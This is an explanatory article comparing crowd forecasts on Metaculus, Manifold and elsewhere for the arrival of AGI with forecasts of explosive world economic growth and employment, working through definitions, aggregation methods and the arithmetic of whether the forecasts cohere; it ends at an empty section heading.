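# Do crowd forecasts of AGI and of economic transformation fit together?

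## Two kinds of forecast and why they should fit together

Forecasting platforms are websites that combine many people's probabilities for future events. AI is one of their main subjects. Some questions are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, roughly an AI system that can do every kind of intellectual task about as well as a person. Others are about the economy, such as how fast world output will grow, how many people will have jobs, and how much a worker will produce in an hour. Metaculus, one such platform, hosts many questions of both kinds.

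The two sets of answers are surprisingly far apart. In early December 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (the AGI question) was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. Metaculus also asks for the first year in which world output will exceed 130% of its highest earlier level, which in practice means the first year of 30% growth. The median on this 130% question was January 2055 on 30 October 2025, from 114 forecasters. That figure comes from the page of a related Metaculus question, *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed…* (2020), which asks about explosive growth in the 15 years after human-level AI (the fifteen-year question). By late February 2026, the median on the 130% question was October 2059, according to a copy kept by the reference site Longterm Wiki.

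So the typical forecast has AGI arriving in a little over three years, and the economic explosion that many people associate with it some 25 years after that. Forecasters also expect only a small fall in employment. In 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (the Labor Hub) put US employment in 2035 only 4% below its 2025 level. Whether these forecasts contradict each other depends on how they were produced and what they measure.

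### How a platform turns many forecasts into one

Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast. On a yes-or-no question, forecasters enter a probability. On a question about a date or a quantity, they shape a bell curve over the possible answers and can add more curves with different weights, according to the Metaculus guide for forecasters. This lets them express beliefs like "probably before 2030, but if not, then much later". A forecast stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it.

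Metaculus combines current forecasts into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Its FAQ gives an unweighted example. If Alex puts 80% on an event and Bailey puts 60%, the community prediction is 70%. If Cedar then joins with 20%, it falls to 60%, the middle of the three forecasts. The mean would have fallen further, to 53%, because it depends on how extreme the outlying forecasts are, while the median barely does.

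For dates and quantities, the site shows quartiles, the three values that divide the combined distribution into four equally likely parts. In October 2026 the Metaculus quartiles for the AGI question, again from about 1,900 forecasters, were 26 March 2028, 8 November 2030 and October 2036, meaning a 25% chance by the first date, 50% by the second and 75% by the third. In October 2025 the quartiles for the 130% question were December 2035, January 2055 and 2123. That forecast therefore gave a 25% chance of 30% growth within about a decade, even though its median was 2055. The early part of the growth distribution overlaps with the late part of the AGI distribution, so comparing only the medians makes the forecasts look more separate than they are.

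Forecasters earn points for accuracy, and the scoring rule gives them the highest expected score when they report what they believe. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect 28 points by entering 80%, but only 21 by entering 90%. This incentive works well for questions that resolve within a year or two, but it is weaker for the fifteen-year question, which stays open until 2061 and is scheduled to resolve in 2100. Metaculus likewise cautions that the Labor Hub's questions run longer than the site's average and that past performance doesn't guarantee future performance.

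In prediction markets, participants instead buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, using real money on Kalshi and Polymarket and play money on Manifold. If a share that pays 100 trades at 25, traders are collectively treating the event as 25% likely. An undated copy of Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year…* showed a 25% chance before 2035, which is close to what the lower quartile on Metaculus implies.

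In a market, a trader who sees two prices that cannot both be right can, in principle, profit by buying the underpriced side and selling the overpriced one, and such trades make the prices more consistent. Metaculus scores each question separately and has no similar way to correct inconsistencies. According to the Metaculus FAQ, community predictions may not add up to 100% even when several questions share a page and only one of the outcomes can occur. Metaculus does let users link two questions in a conditional pair, where forecasters give the probability of one event if another happens and if it does not. But conditional pairs accept only yes-or-no questions, so nobody can use them to link an AGI date directly to a growth date.

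### What the economic measures count

Gross world product (GWP) is the world economy's total output in a year, adjusted for inflation. It has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. At 30% a year, output would double in under three years. The 130% question compares each year with the highest earlier level, so a rebound from a war or a depression doesn't count as explosive growth. GWP leaves out whatever has no price, such as unpaid care or a free AI tutor, and doesn't show who receives the income.

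Four measures describe work. The employment-to-population ratio is the share of the adult civilian population that has a job. The labor force participation rate is the share of that population in the labor force, which includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job. Labor productivity is output per hour worked.

The first three can react very differently to the same shock. Take a town of 100 adults in which 60 have jobs, 3 are looking and 37 are doing neither, and suppose that AI eliminates ten jobs:

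| | Before | The ten stop looking | The ten keep looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.8% | 5.7% | 20.6% |
| Participation rate | 63% | 53% | 63% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | 60% | 50% | 50% |

People who stop looking for work are not officially counted as unemployed, so mass job loss could leave the unemployment rate almost unchanged. The participation rate includes both people who are working and people who are looking for work, so it doesn't fall when people lose their jobs but keep looking. The employment-to-population ratio falls in both cases, which makes it the most useful of the three here, but it doesn't reflect cuts in hours or pay, and it also declines as a population ages.

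If machines kept output level and hours per worker stayed the same, productivity in this town would rise by a fifth, whether the gains went to the remaining workers or to the owners of the machines. Measured productivity also depends on people reporting their hours accurately. Forecasters on the Labor Hub point to "dark leisure", in which employees who finish early thanks to AI may stay at their desks and do something else because they have little reason to give the saved time to their employer. Official figures would then understate AI's effect on productivity.

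### Ability, potential and impact

Some definitions of advanced AI concern what a system can do, while others concern its effect on the economy. The AGI question uses the first kind of definition. It resolves when a system passes a set of tests, even if nobody has bought the system or earned anything from it.

Transformative AI is the usual name for the economic version, and its definitions are less precise than they look. The best-known one comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and a Metaculus user, nostramus, set it out in a draft question on AGI and growth. Cotra started from the Industrial Revolution, when the growth rate of gross world product rose about tenfold, from 0.1% a year before 1700 to 1% after 1850. Transformative AI would bring another tenfold increase, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. At that pace the world economy would more than double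 within four years.

Cotra's definition is about *potential* impact, because the tenfold acceleration assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy on explosive growth, which it defines as more than 30% a year, shortens Cotra's definition to AI "which drives" GWP to grow at 20–30%. This version omits her assumption and, read literally, requires the growth to happen. The research group Convergence Analysis stays closer to the original, with AI "capable enough" to transform society on the scale of the industrial or agricultural revolutions.

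The choice of definition affects the date. If AI that could raise growth tenfold appeared in 2030 and companies took 20 years to adopt it, transformative AI would arrive in 2030 on Cotra's definition and around 2050 on the shorter definition, read literally. Metaculus also has a question on the date of transformative AI, and in February 2026 Longterm Wiki recorded its median as May 2040, from 169 forecasters. That is about ten years after the AGI date and almost 20 before the growth date recorded on the same page. Some of the spread between such forecasts may come from differences in definition.

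### The steps between ability and output

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues that scores on benchmarks, the standardized tests developers use to compare their models, are a poor guide to when AI will do a job. Its main example is GDPval, which OpenAI built at great expense from realistic tasks in many occupations. Epoch AI still considers it an unreliable early sign of job automation.

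Next, the system has to be cheaper than the people it would replace, and there must be enough computing power to run it in large numbers. Then it has to be deployed, which requires companies to buy it, regulators to allow it and customers to tolerate it. Only 15% of workers were using AI daily in May 2026, according to the Labor Hub.

Then companies have to reorganize around it, and this may be the slowest part. One forecaster quoted on the Hub expects much of the change to come from new companies built around AI, and thinks they will need several years to displace the old ones. That forecaster cites photo processing, where employment took from 2010 to 2015 to fall by half even though the technology was practically obsolete. Another expects many jobs to survive at least until 2030 because some part of each still needs a person.

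Finally, the gains have to be large enough to push world output past the threshold, and even a huge boom in a few rich countries could easily fall short. Suppose economies producing a quarter of GWP adopted AI at full speed while the rest went on growing at 3%. Those leading economies would have to grow by 111% in a single year for the world to grow by 30%.

These waits can overlap, and some can begin before AGI arrives. Companies already use weaker systems, so growth might take off before any system passes the AGI question's tests. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed, will the world…* (the lag question) asks when GWP will first be 25% above every earlier year, and it allows negative answers. Its lower quartile in October 2025 was −1.59 years, from 65 forecasters.

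### What it takes for forecasts to contradict each other

A set of forecasts is coherent if one person could hold all of them without breaking the rules of probability. This means that at least one joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of AGI date and growth date, implies every forecast in the set.

Forecasts of AGI in 2030 and explosive growth in 2055 pass this test, because a person who holds both believes in a long delay. The implied lag is the delay that follows from comparing two separate forecasts. Subtracting one median from the other gives a lag of nearly 25 years here, but this is only a first approximation, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the difference. The AGI forecast is also consistent with Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*, where 36 forecasters had a median of 4.39% in June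 2026, because a system announced in April 2030 would have little time to affect that year's output.

A forecast of AGI and a forecast of growth can contradict each other only when a third forecast links them. Suppose a forecaster, Dana, gives a 60% chance to AGI by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance to a year of 30% growth by the end of 2040. These two forecasts are consistent. She then adds that if AGI does come by 2030, there is a 90% chance of such a year within the following ten. Multiplying 60% by 90% implies at least a 54% chance of explosive growth by the end of 2040, which contradicts her 10%. She has to change one of her three numbers, but the rules of probability don't determine which. If her third forecast had been 15%, the product would have been 9% and the three forecasts would have been consistent.

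Metaculus has several forecasts that could play this third role, but they seem to disagree with one another. The median on the lag question was 3.35 years in July 2026, from 69 forecasters. That is hard to reconcile with a wait of 25 years, even though the lag question's threshold is a little lower. On the fifteen-year question, 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance in October 2025. But the forecasts in the Five Years After AGI series, a set of questions about the world at that point, are much more moderate, with a median of 7.41% for world growth in October 2026, from 35 forecasters.

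There is a further complication, which is that the community prediction is not a person. Suppose that three people answer all three questions, each in a perfectly consistent way:

| | AGI arrives | Years of delay | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2 | 2030 |
| Ben | 2030 | 30 | 2060 |
| Chloe | 2050 | 5 | 2055 |
| Median | 2030 | 5 | 2055 |

The bottom row would be inconsistent as one person's opinion, since 2030 plus 5 is not 2055, but nobody in the table has made a mistake. On Metaculus, the two questions also have different sets of forecasters. About 1,900 people answered the AGI question and 114 answered the 130% question, so more than nine in ten of those who gave an AGI date did not give a growth date.

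## What the AGI and growth questions ask, and the dates they give

The significance of the gap between 2030 and 2055 depends on what has to happen by each date. The AGI question resolves when a single AI system passes four tests. Metaculus has several growth questions, and each requires world output to cross a different threshold.

### The tests for AGI

According to the question's text on Metaculus, each of the four tests is something that at least some people can do:

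- The system has to hold up in a two-hour Turing test, a conversation in which human judges try to tell a machine from a person. Both can send text, images and audio. The judges' job is to ask hard questions that favor the person.
- With suitable robot hardware and ordinary written instructions, it has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979, or something comparable. One successful demonstration is enough.
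- It has to average at least 90% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. An older version of the wording also set a minimum of 75% in every subject.
- It has to solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, counting only its first answer to each.

One unified system has to do all this, so a developer can't just combine four specialized programs. The system should be able, for example, to report on its progress while it builds the car. The question can resolve through a direct demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that the system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. It resolves to the date when the public first hears of the system and its abilities, even if the committee takes another year to agree that it qualifies.

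These criteria don't limit the cost. A laboratory could spend ten million dollars on computing power to build one model Ferrari, and the question would still resolve. The system also doesn't have to be available to anyone outside the laboratory. Apart from building the model car, which might take a robot days, none of the tasks takes very long. Most jobs depend on remembering what a client wanted last month and carrying a plan through several weeks of interruptions, and a system could pass all four tests without being able to do either.

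Some people think the bar is too low even as a definition of AGI. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% in April 2026. This is weak evidence, because the market is tiny and its resolution depends on whether its creator feels comfortable using the term AGI for a system that meets that bar.

The robotics test, though, sets a higher bar than economic transformation requires. Software that could do the work of every accountant, programmer and call center in the world would not count as AGI here if it couldn't control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. Forecasters seem to expect this test to delay AGI. In August 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was March 2029, from 174 forecasters. About two months later the median for all four AGI tests was June 2033. Leading models had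 already reached the required average on MMLU in 2024, so the robotics test is the most likely reason for most of the extra four years. The comparison is loose, since the two Turing tests differ in detail and the AGI question has about ten times as many forecasters.

So the AGI date could come well before AI is cheap and reliable enough to matter economically, or some time after. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and unusually accurate forecasters, uses a definition of AGI that includes cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the system must outperform top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times what a person costs. In a survey from April and May 2026, the panel's median date was 2050, about 20 years later than the Metaculus date, even though LEAP's definition doesn't require a robot. Some of the difference must come from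 who is on the panel, and some from the requirement to outperform top experts. But the four Metaculus tests don't include cost, so the Metaculus date isn't a forecast of when AI workers will be affordable.

### The weaker AGI question and the current dates

Metaculus also has an earlier, easier version of the question. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and…* (Anthony, 2020) also sets four tests, none of which involves a robot. The system has to pass the kind of Turing test required for the silver prize in the Loebner competition, an old contest for chatbots. It has to score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. It also has to match the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, and learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore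 all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

These tests look modest for 2026, yet the question was still open in October. About 1,800 forecasters on Metaculus then gave a median date of 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. This may be partly because no company earns anything by making its best model learn an old Atari game under these exact conditions. The Ferrari task could be delayed for the same reason. The forecast dates therefore depend partly on when someone chooses to run the tests, although the committee and the rule that allows comparable demonstrations reduce this problem for the main AGI question.

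For that question, the more recent median is 15 April 2030, since the Metaculus page that shows it also links to a post from 10 November 2026. This is about seven months earlier than the October 2026 median of November 2030. The October median and quartiles may be several months old, because a copy from July showed exactly the same values. No quartiles are available for the newer median, so the October ones are the best guide to the spread.

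Forecasts about AGI itself fit together only loosely. The October page also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, and the median of 357 Metaculus forecasters was 28.1 months. Added to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI, this puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the October median for AGI. Read literally, these medians imply that an AI that far outperforms people will arrive before one that can assemble a model car, which the AGI question requires. This is not a strict contradiction, because adding medians is crude and the quartiles for the wait run from about eight months to almost ten years, but it does suggest that many people answer each question separately.

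### How much growth each question requires

The 130% question requires output to rise by more than 30% in one year. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles…* (Kiely, 2020) requires slower growth over a longer period. Doubling in four years takes average growth of 18.9% a year, since the fourth root of 2 is about 1.189. This is just below the 20–30% range in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

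Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%?* (2020) has the lowest threshold. Ten years at 6% would leave the world economy 79% larger. The highest growth in any modern year was about 6.6%, in 1964, according to the description of the Manifold market *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?*. Passing the threshold would therefore take a decade of growth averaging close to that record.

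Two other questions are useful as checks. One concerns a bet by the economist Bryan Caplan, who wagered that there would be no year of 30% growth before 2043. The other, Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be…*, is about the highest growth in any single year of this century. Most of these readings come from within three weeks of each other:

| Event | Growth needed | Forecast (quartiles) | Forecasters | Reading |
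|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average above 6% | 6% a year for ten years | December 2052 (December 2037 to 2123) | 36 | June 2025 |
| Output doubles within four years, before 2050 | 18.9% a year for four years | 43% | 92 | 27 October 2025 |
| Output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak | 30% in one year | January 2055 (December 2035 to 2123) | 114 | 30 October 2025 |
| The same, before 2043 | 30% in one year | 15% | 43 | 13 November 2025 |
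| Highest growth in any year this century | n/a | 11.2% (7.21% to 30.1%) | 51 | 8 November 2025 |

The middle half of the 130% distribution covers 87 years, compared with about eight and a half for the AGI distribution in October 2026. Forecasters on the ten-year question put 20.2% on dates after 2170, which is also where those who think it will never happen have to put their probability.

These events overlap, but one does not always imply another. A four-year doubling practically guarantees a ten-year average above 6%, which requires total growth of only 79%. The average would fall short only if output shrank by more than a tenth over the other six years. A single year of 30% growth is not quite enough to guarantee that average. If the other nine years had growth of 3%, the average would be 5.4%. One year of 30% also does not guarantee a four-year doubling, which would need about 15% in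 each of the other three years. Output could also double in four years without any year of 30%, if it grew at a steady 19% a year.

In a lasting boom, though, all three events would probably happen close together. Suppose growth starts at 3% and the rate rises by a quarter every year, to 3.75%, then 4.7% and so on. The ten-year average passes 6% in the seventh year, the first four-year doubling is complete in the tenth, and growth exceeds 30% in the eleventh. If growth instead jumped overnight from 3% to just over 30% and stayed there, the 30% year would come first, the ten-year average would pass 6% in the second year, and the first four-year doubling would be complete in the third. A consistent forecaster should therefore give the three events similar dates and usually put the 30% year last, unless they expect a very sudden take-off.

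### Where the growth forecasts agree

The forecasts for the 130% question and for a four-year doubling match almost perfectly. Forecasters gave the 130% question a 25% chance by December 2035 and a 50% chance by January 2055. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches about 43% by the end of 2049. Forecasters also gave a 43% chance to a four-year doubling before 2050. The 130% figure should perhaps be a little lower, since the doubling is usually easier to reach, but closer agreement shouldn't be expected from crowds of this size.

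Despite this agreement, individual forecasters disagree a lot. In December 2024, when the forecast for the four-year doubling was 34%, at least a quarter of the individual forecasts were 5% or lower and at least a quarter were 50% or higher, according to Metaculus. Cotra was near the optimistic end, with estimates of about 50% for transformative AI by 2050 and about 80% by 2100, according to the report from Open Philanthropy, although her definition concerns only AI's potential impact.

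The ten-year question fits less neatly. In June 2025 its median was December 2052. A month later, a list of related questions on Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023) gave October 2050 as the median for the 130% question. So forecasters expected a year of 30% growth two years before a decade that averaged 6%. This order is possible in a sudden take-off, but the gap should then be about one year. By 2026 the order had reversed. The 130% median was October 2059 in February, while the ten-year median had barely moved, to January 2053, in June. Differences of a few years between these medians mean very little, since the 130% median moved by almost five years between October 2025 and February 2026 while the number of forecasters stayed at 114.

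The two dates are close, so forecasters seem to expect growth either to stay roughly normal or to become explosive. An economy that grows by 6% or 8% a year for decades would satisfy the ten-year question without ever coming near 30% growth. If forecasters took that possibility seriously, the ten-year median should be much earlier than the 130% median.

Forecasts on two other questions, about the order of events, are more compatible with a gradual rise. In September 2025, 222 forecasters gave a 57% chance that output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed this test in 2018 as a definition of slow take-off. On Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling…* (2022), 45 forecasters gave a 61% chance to a similar sequence, in which a period of about 9% annual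 growth comes before one of 41%. Both forecasts are hard to compare with the dates because forecasters may assume that some kind of take-off happens.

### Where they contradict each other

The clearest conflicts involve forecasts of the same event. In 2023 Caplan made his bet with Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who also wrote the Metaculus question on world growth in 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan pays Barnett $2,000 if gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak in any year by 1 January 2043. If not, Barnett pays Caplan $500. They set both amounts in S&P 500 holdings at the July 2023 price, because Caplan thought $2,000 would be trivial in a world where he had lost. Barnett argues that people can copy AI workers cheaply and build hardware for them much faster than anyone can raise children. Caplan expects hundreds of bottlenecks, especially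 political ones, and points out that building permits alone can take a decade.

At these stakes, Barnett comes out ahead on average if the chance of a 30% year is above 20%, and Caplan does if it is below. On 13 November 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet that real gross world product will…* (2024) was 85% for Caplan, which leaves 15% for Barnett. Two weeks earlier, the forecast on the 130% question was a 25% chance of a 30% year by the end of 2035, seven years before the bet's deadline. If the probability rises evenly after that, it reaches about 34% by the end of 2042. Caplan's side was therefore the better bet according to the first forecast, but Barnett's was according to the second.

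The conflict already existed in late 2024. In December the Caplan question implied about 16%, while the median on the 130% question that autumn was March 2051, according to Metaculus. The conflict also doesn't depend on the October reading, because the much later distribution from February 2026, which Longterm Wiki recorded, still gave a 25% chance by August 2038.

The detailed rules don't seem to explain the difference. Metaculus resolves its questions on Caplan's bets by the outcome he publicly states, according to a Manifold copy of another question in the series, *Will Bryan Caplan win bet that global temperature will not rise more…*. Official figures for 2042 will not exist on 1 January 2043, so in practice the bet may cover one year less. The bet is also off if Caplan or Barnett dies, but that wouldn't make Caplan the winner. None of this comes close to halving the probability. The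 difference was even larger on Manifold, where traders in July 2025 gave a 45% chance of a year of more than 30% growth before 2043, on another version of *Will the world economy grow by more than 30% in a single year…*.

Forecasts of the *level* of world output don't fit the growth forecasts either. In October 2025, the page for *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?* (Beck, 2022) listed a related question on gross world product, with medians of $101 trillion for 2025, $129 trillion for 2030 and $175 trillion for 2035. These medians imply growth of 5.0% a year up to 2030 and 6.3% a year from 2030 to 2035. If growth then stayed at 6.3%, the ten-year average would pass 6% in 2038, but the question on when that will happen had a median of December 2052. In November 2025, the Metaculus median for growth in 2030 was only 3.79%. For both the level forecasts and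 this growth forecast to be right, the world economy would have to boom in the late 2020s and slow down again by 2030. Only 13 people had forecast the levels, so this conflict deserves much less weight than the one over Caplan's bet.

The largest gap is between the 130% question and the question about the century's highest growth. On 8 November 2025, the upper quartile for the highest growth was 30.1%, which means about a 25% chance that growth will exceed 30% in at least one year before 2101. Nine days earlier, the forecast on the 130% question was a 50% chance of such a year by January 2055, which becomes about 67% by the end of 2100 if the probability rises evenly.

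If output in some year is more than 30% above every earlier year, it is also more than 30% above the year before, so that year's growth rate exceeds 30%. The probability of growth above 30% on the highest-growth question should therefore be at least as high as the probability on the 130% question, but it was well under half as high. By August 2026, with 52 forecasters, the upper quartile on the highest-growth question had fallen to 28.9%, which implies less than a 25% chance of a year with 30% growth.

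The upper end of this forecast has been very unstable. In February 2025 the upper quartile was 76.1%, and there was a 5.8% chance of growth above 10,000% in a single year, according to Metaculus. The chance of a 30% year was then between 25% and 50%, which was less clearly at odds with the 130% question. The number of forecasters rose only from 46 to 51 by November, so either the newcomers or a few people changing their minds removed most of the probability on extreme outcomes. The median hardly moved, from 11.5% to 11.2%.

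The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe does little to explain this gap, because their problem came from adding a median delay to a median date, and here everyone is forecasting the same event by the same deadline. If the same people answered both questions consistently, the median of their probabilities would be the same on both. The gap must therefore come from different people answering, from people contradicting themselves, or from the way the site combines whole curves rather than single probabilities.

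Much of the gap is probably because different people answer the two questions. A question that begins "In which year will..." is likely to attract people who believe explosive growth will come, and its wording leads them to think about when. Forecasters asked for the century's highest growth rate naturally start from today's 3% and the record of 6.6% and work upward. Most go beyond the record, since even the lower quartile is 7.21%. But the median of 11.3% would double the world economy in six and a half years, which is extraordinary but still far short of explosive growth.

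Which growth question is used affects the comparison with AGI more than any difference in the AGI date. Explosive growth comes about 25 years after AGI on the 130% question, but on the other it probably doesn't come this century, so there is no lag to measure.

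## Turning an AGI date into a growth date

The quickest way to get a delay from the two forecasts is to subtract the AGI median from the growth median. The latest AGI forecast with quartiles, from October 2026, had a median of 8 November 2030, which is 24.2 years before the growth median of January 2055. But the growth forecast is a year older than the AGI forecast, and the result depends on which forecasts are compared. The AGI median from October 2025 was June 2033, which is 21.6 years before January 2055. The growth median from February 2026 was October 2059, which is 28.9 years after the AGI median of November 2030.

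All of these gaps are several times longer than the July 2026 median of 3.35 years on the lag question, where Metaculus forecasters directly estimate the delay between AGI and a year of 25% growth. Some of the difference is real disagreement, but some comes from calculating the gaps by subtraction.

### Why medians don't add up

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2050. Whichever it is, she thinks explosive growth is equally likely to follow at once, after 3 years or after 30. Her median AGI date is 2030 and her median delay is 3 years, which add up to 2033. But these are the nine combinations, all equally likely:

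| | No delay | 3 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2028 | 2028 | 2031 | 2058 |
| AGI in 2030 | 2030 | 2033 | 2060 |
| AGI in 2050 | 2050 | 2053 | 2080 |

When the nine dates are sorted, the fifth is 2050, so her median date for explosive growth is 17 years later than the sum of her medians. Growth comes late if either stage is slow, and five of the nine combinations have at least one slow stage.

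The medians of two independent quantities add up to the median of their sum when both distributions are symmetric, but neither of these is. In October 2026, the lower quartile for AGI was less than three years before the median and the upper quartile was almost six years after it. The distribution on the lag question is also about twice as wide above the median as below it.

Subtracting the median AGI date from the median growth date can also mislead because explosive growth may never happen. Suppose someone is certain that AGI will arrive at the start of 2030. He gives explosive growth a 2% chance of starting in each of the next 30 years, for a total of 60%, and a 40% chance of never happening. His cumulative probability reaches 50% after 25 years, so his median growth date is 2055 and subtraction gives a delay of 25 years. But if explosive growth does happen, he rates it as equally likely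 to start before or after the 15-year mark. Much of the 25-year gap therefore comes from his doubt about whether explosive growth will happen at all, rather than from how long he expects it to take.

### Adding the forecast delay to the AGI date

A better method is to combine the full distributions for AGI and for the delay. The lag question's title describes the delay in years "before (or after)" AGI, so it is unclear whether a positive number means before or after. It must mean after, because otherwise the median of 3.35 years would put explosive growth around the middle of 2027, and Metaculus forecasters expected growth of only 4.39% in 2030, with an upper quartile of 6.01%.

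In October 2025 the quartiles on the lag question were −1.59, 3.36 and 13.7 years. These figures come from a list of related forecasts on the page of the fifteen-year question, Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020). Forecasters gave a 25% chance that explosive growth would begin more than a year and a half before AGI. The median had hardly changed by July 2026, so it is reasonable to use these quartiles with the October 2026 quartiles for AGI.

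The scale runs from 50 years before AGI to 50 years after and has no option for "never", so forecasters who don't expect such a year can only put their probability beyond the upper end. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put only 5.9% of their probability there and 5.3% beyond the lower end.

To combine the two forecasts by hand, divide each one into four equally likely parts and choose one value to represent each part. For AGI, reasonable values are 2027, 2029, 2033 and 2050. For the delay, they are −6, 1, 8 and 25 years. The two middle values in each set are about halfway between the quartiles. The outer ones are guesses, because quartiles don't show how far the tails stretch. If the delay is independent of the AGI date, all 16 sums are equally likely:

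| | 6 years before | 1 year after | 8 years after | 25 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 2027 | 2021 | 2028 | 2035 | 2052 |
| AGI in 2029 | 2023 | 2030 | 2037 | 2054 |
| AGI in 2033 | 2027 | 2034 | 2041 | 2058 |
| AGI in 2050 | 2044 | 2051 | 2058 | 2075 |

The eighth and ninth dates in order are 2037 and 2041, so the median is about 2039. It stays between 2036 and 2039 if we instead guess 2040 or 2100 for the late AGI date, or 50 years before AGI for the early boom.

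Two of the 16 dates, however, are already in the past. Explosive growth hasn't happened yet, so it can come six years before AGI only if AGI arrives after 2032. The delay therefore can't be fully independent of the AGI date. A simple repair is to pair the whole "6 years before" quarter with AGI in 2050 and let the other three delays combine freely with the other three AGI dates. Both original forecasts stay as they were, but the median moves to somewhere between 2041 and 2044. The table sets this version beside the October 2025 forecast on the 130% question:

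| Chance of explosive growth by then | AGI date plus delay, repaired | 130% question |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2034 to 2035 | December 2035 |
| 50% | 2041 to 2044 | January 2055 |
| 75% | 2044 to 2052 | 2123 |

The lower quartiles almost match, but the later parts of the distributions differ. The forecast from the 130% question puts a lot of probability on the boom coming in the next century or not at all, while the forecast from the lag question puts very little there.

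This may be because people answering the lag question ignore the futures in which there is no boom. The question's title is about the time between two events, which implies that both will happen. If the repaired calculation held for only 60% of futures and the other 40% had no boom, the median would be about 2053, very close to the date from the 130% question. Some forecasters may also have a different event in mind. The repaired median is close to the forecast date for transformative AI (May 2040, as of February 2026), and many definitions of that term require only that AI *could* make growth explode.

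### A limit that doesn't depend on independence

Perhaps the delay depends on the AGI date in some other way that would push growth back to 2055. It can't go quite that far. The forecasts give a 75% chance that AGI arrives by October 2036 and a 75% chance that the delay is at most 13.7 years. Each condition fails in 25% of futures. Even if the failures never overlap, at least one condition fails in at most 50% of futures, so both must hold in the other 50%. Whenever both hold, explosive growth comes by the middle of 2050. The general rule, with X as the AGI date and Y as the delay, is

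P(X + Y ≤ a + b) ≥ P(X ≤ a) + P(Y ≤ b) − 1

for any values of a and b. Setting both at their upper quartiles gives 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. One person who held both forecasts would therefore need a median growth date no later than about mid-2050, whatever she believed about the connection between them.

To get close to that limit, she would have to think that the later AGI arrives, the shorter the delay will be. This is somewhat plausible, because if AGI takes until 2045, companies will have had two decades to reorganize around weaker systems, and growth could follow quickly. But obstacles such as regulation or a shortage of chips could slow down both stages, which would make the delay longer when AGI is late. If the delay always rose with the AGI date, the median growth date would be the sum of the two medians, early 2034.

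The gap between the limit of mid-2050 and 2055 is too small to prove much, because the readings come from different dates. In early 2025 the upper quartile for AGI was 2039, according to Longterm Wiki, and the upper quartile for the delay was 13.8 years, which puts the limit at around 2053. The median on the 130% question was March 2051 in the autumn of 2024 and October 2050 in July 2025, according to Metaculus. Both dates are before 2053, so the forecasts did not strictly contradict each other at that time.

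In October 2025, the median forecast for AGI was June 2033. The limit would fall before January 2055 only if the upper quartile for AGI was earlier than about April 2041. If the upper quartile was about nine years after the median, as in early 2025, it would have been in 2042, and the forecasts would again have been barely compatible.

The most recent readings fit together less well. In February 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded an upper quartile of 16.4 years for the delay. Adding that to the AGI date of October 2036 gives a limit of early 2053, more than six years before the October 2059 median that the same page recorded for the 130% question. But forecasters moved their AGI date much closer between those readings, and they may have brought the growth date forward since February too.

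The same rule produces a much clearer conflict in the tail. If the chance of a delay longer than 50 years is about 6%, the forecasts imply at least a 69% chance of a year with 25% growth by late 2086. In August 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median for the century's highest growth rate was 11.3%, and their upper quartile was 28.9%. If probability is spread evenly between those values, they gave only about a 30% chance that growth would reach 25% in at least one year this century. For the forecasts to be compatible, the chance of a delay longer than 50 years would have to be about 45%.

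These limits apply to one person's beliefs. A crowd's medians can break them even if each forecaster is consistent, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe. The lag question also has only 60 to 70 forecasters, compared with 1,900 for the AGI question.

The difference in thresholds matters much less than the difference in crowds. In the earlier example of a growth rate that rises by a quarter every year, growth would pass the lag question's 25% threshold only one year before it passed 30%. Growth could take decades to get from 25% to 30% only if it leveled off in between. Few forecasters seem to expect that, since the crowd on the highest-growth question put just five or six percentage points of probability between 25% and its upper quartile of 28.9%.

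### Starting from the fifteen-year question

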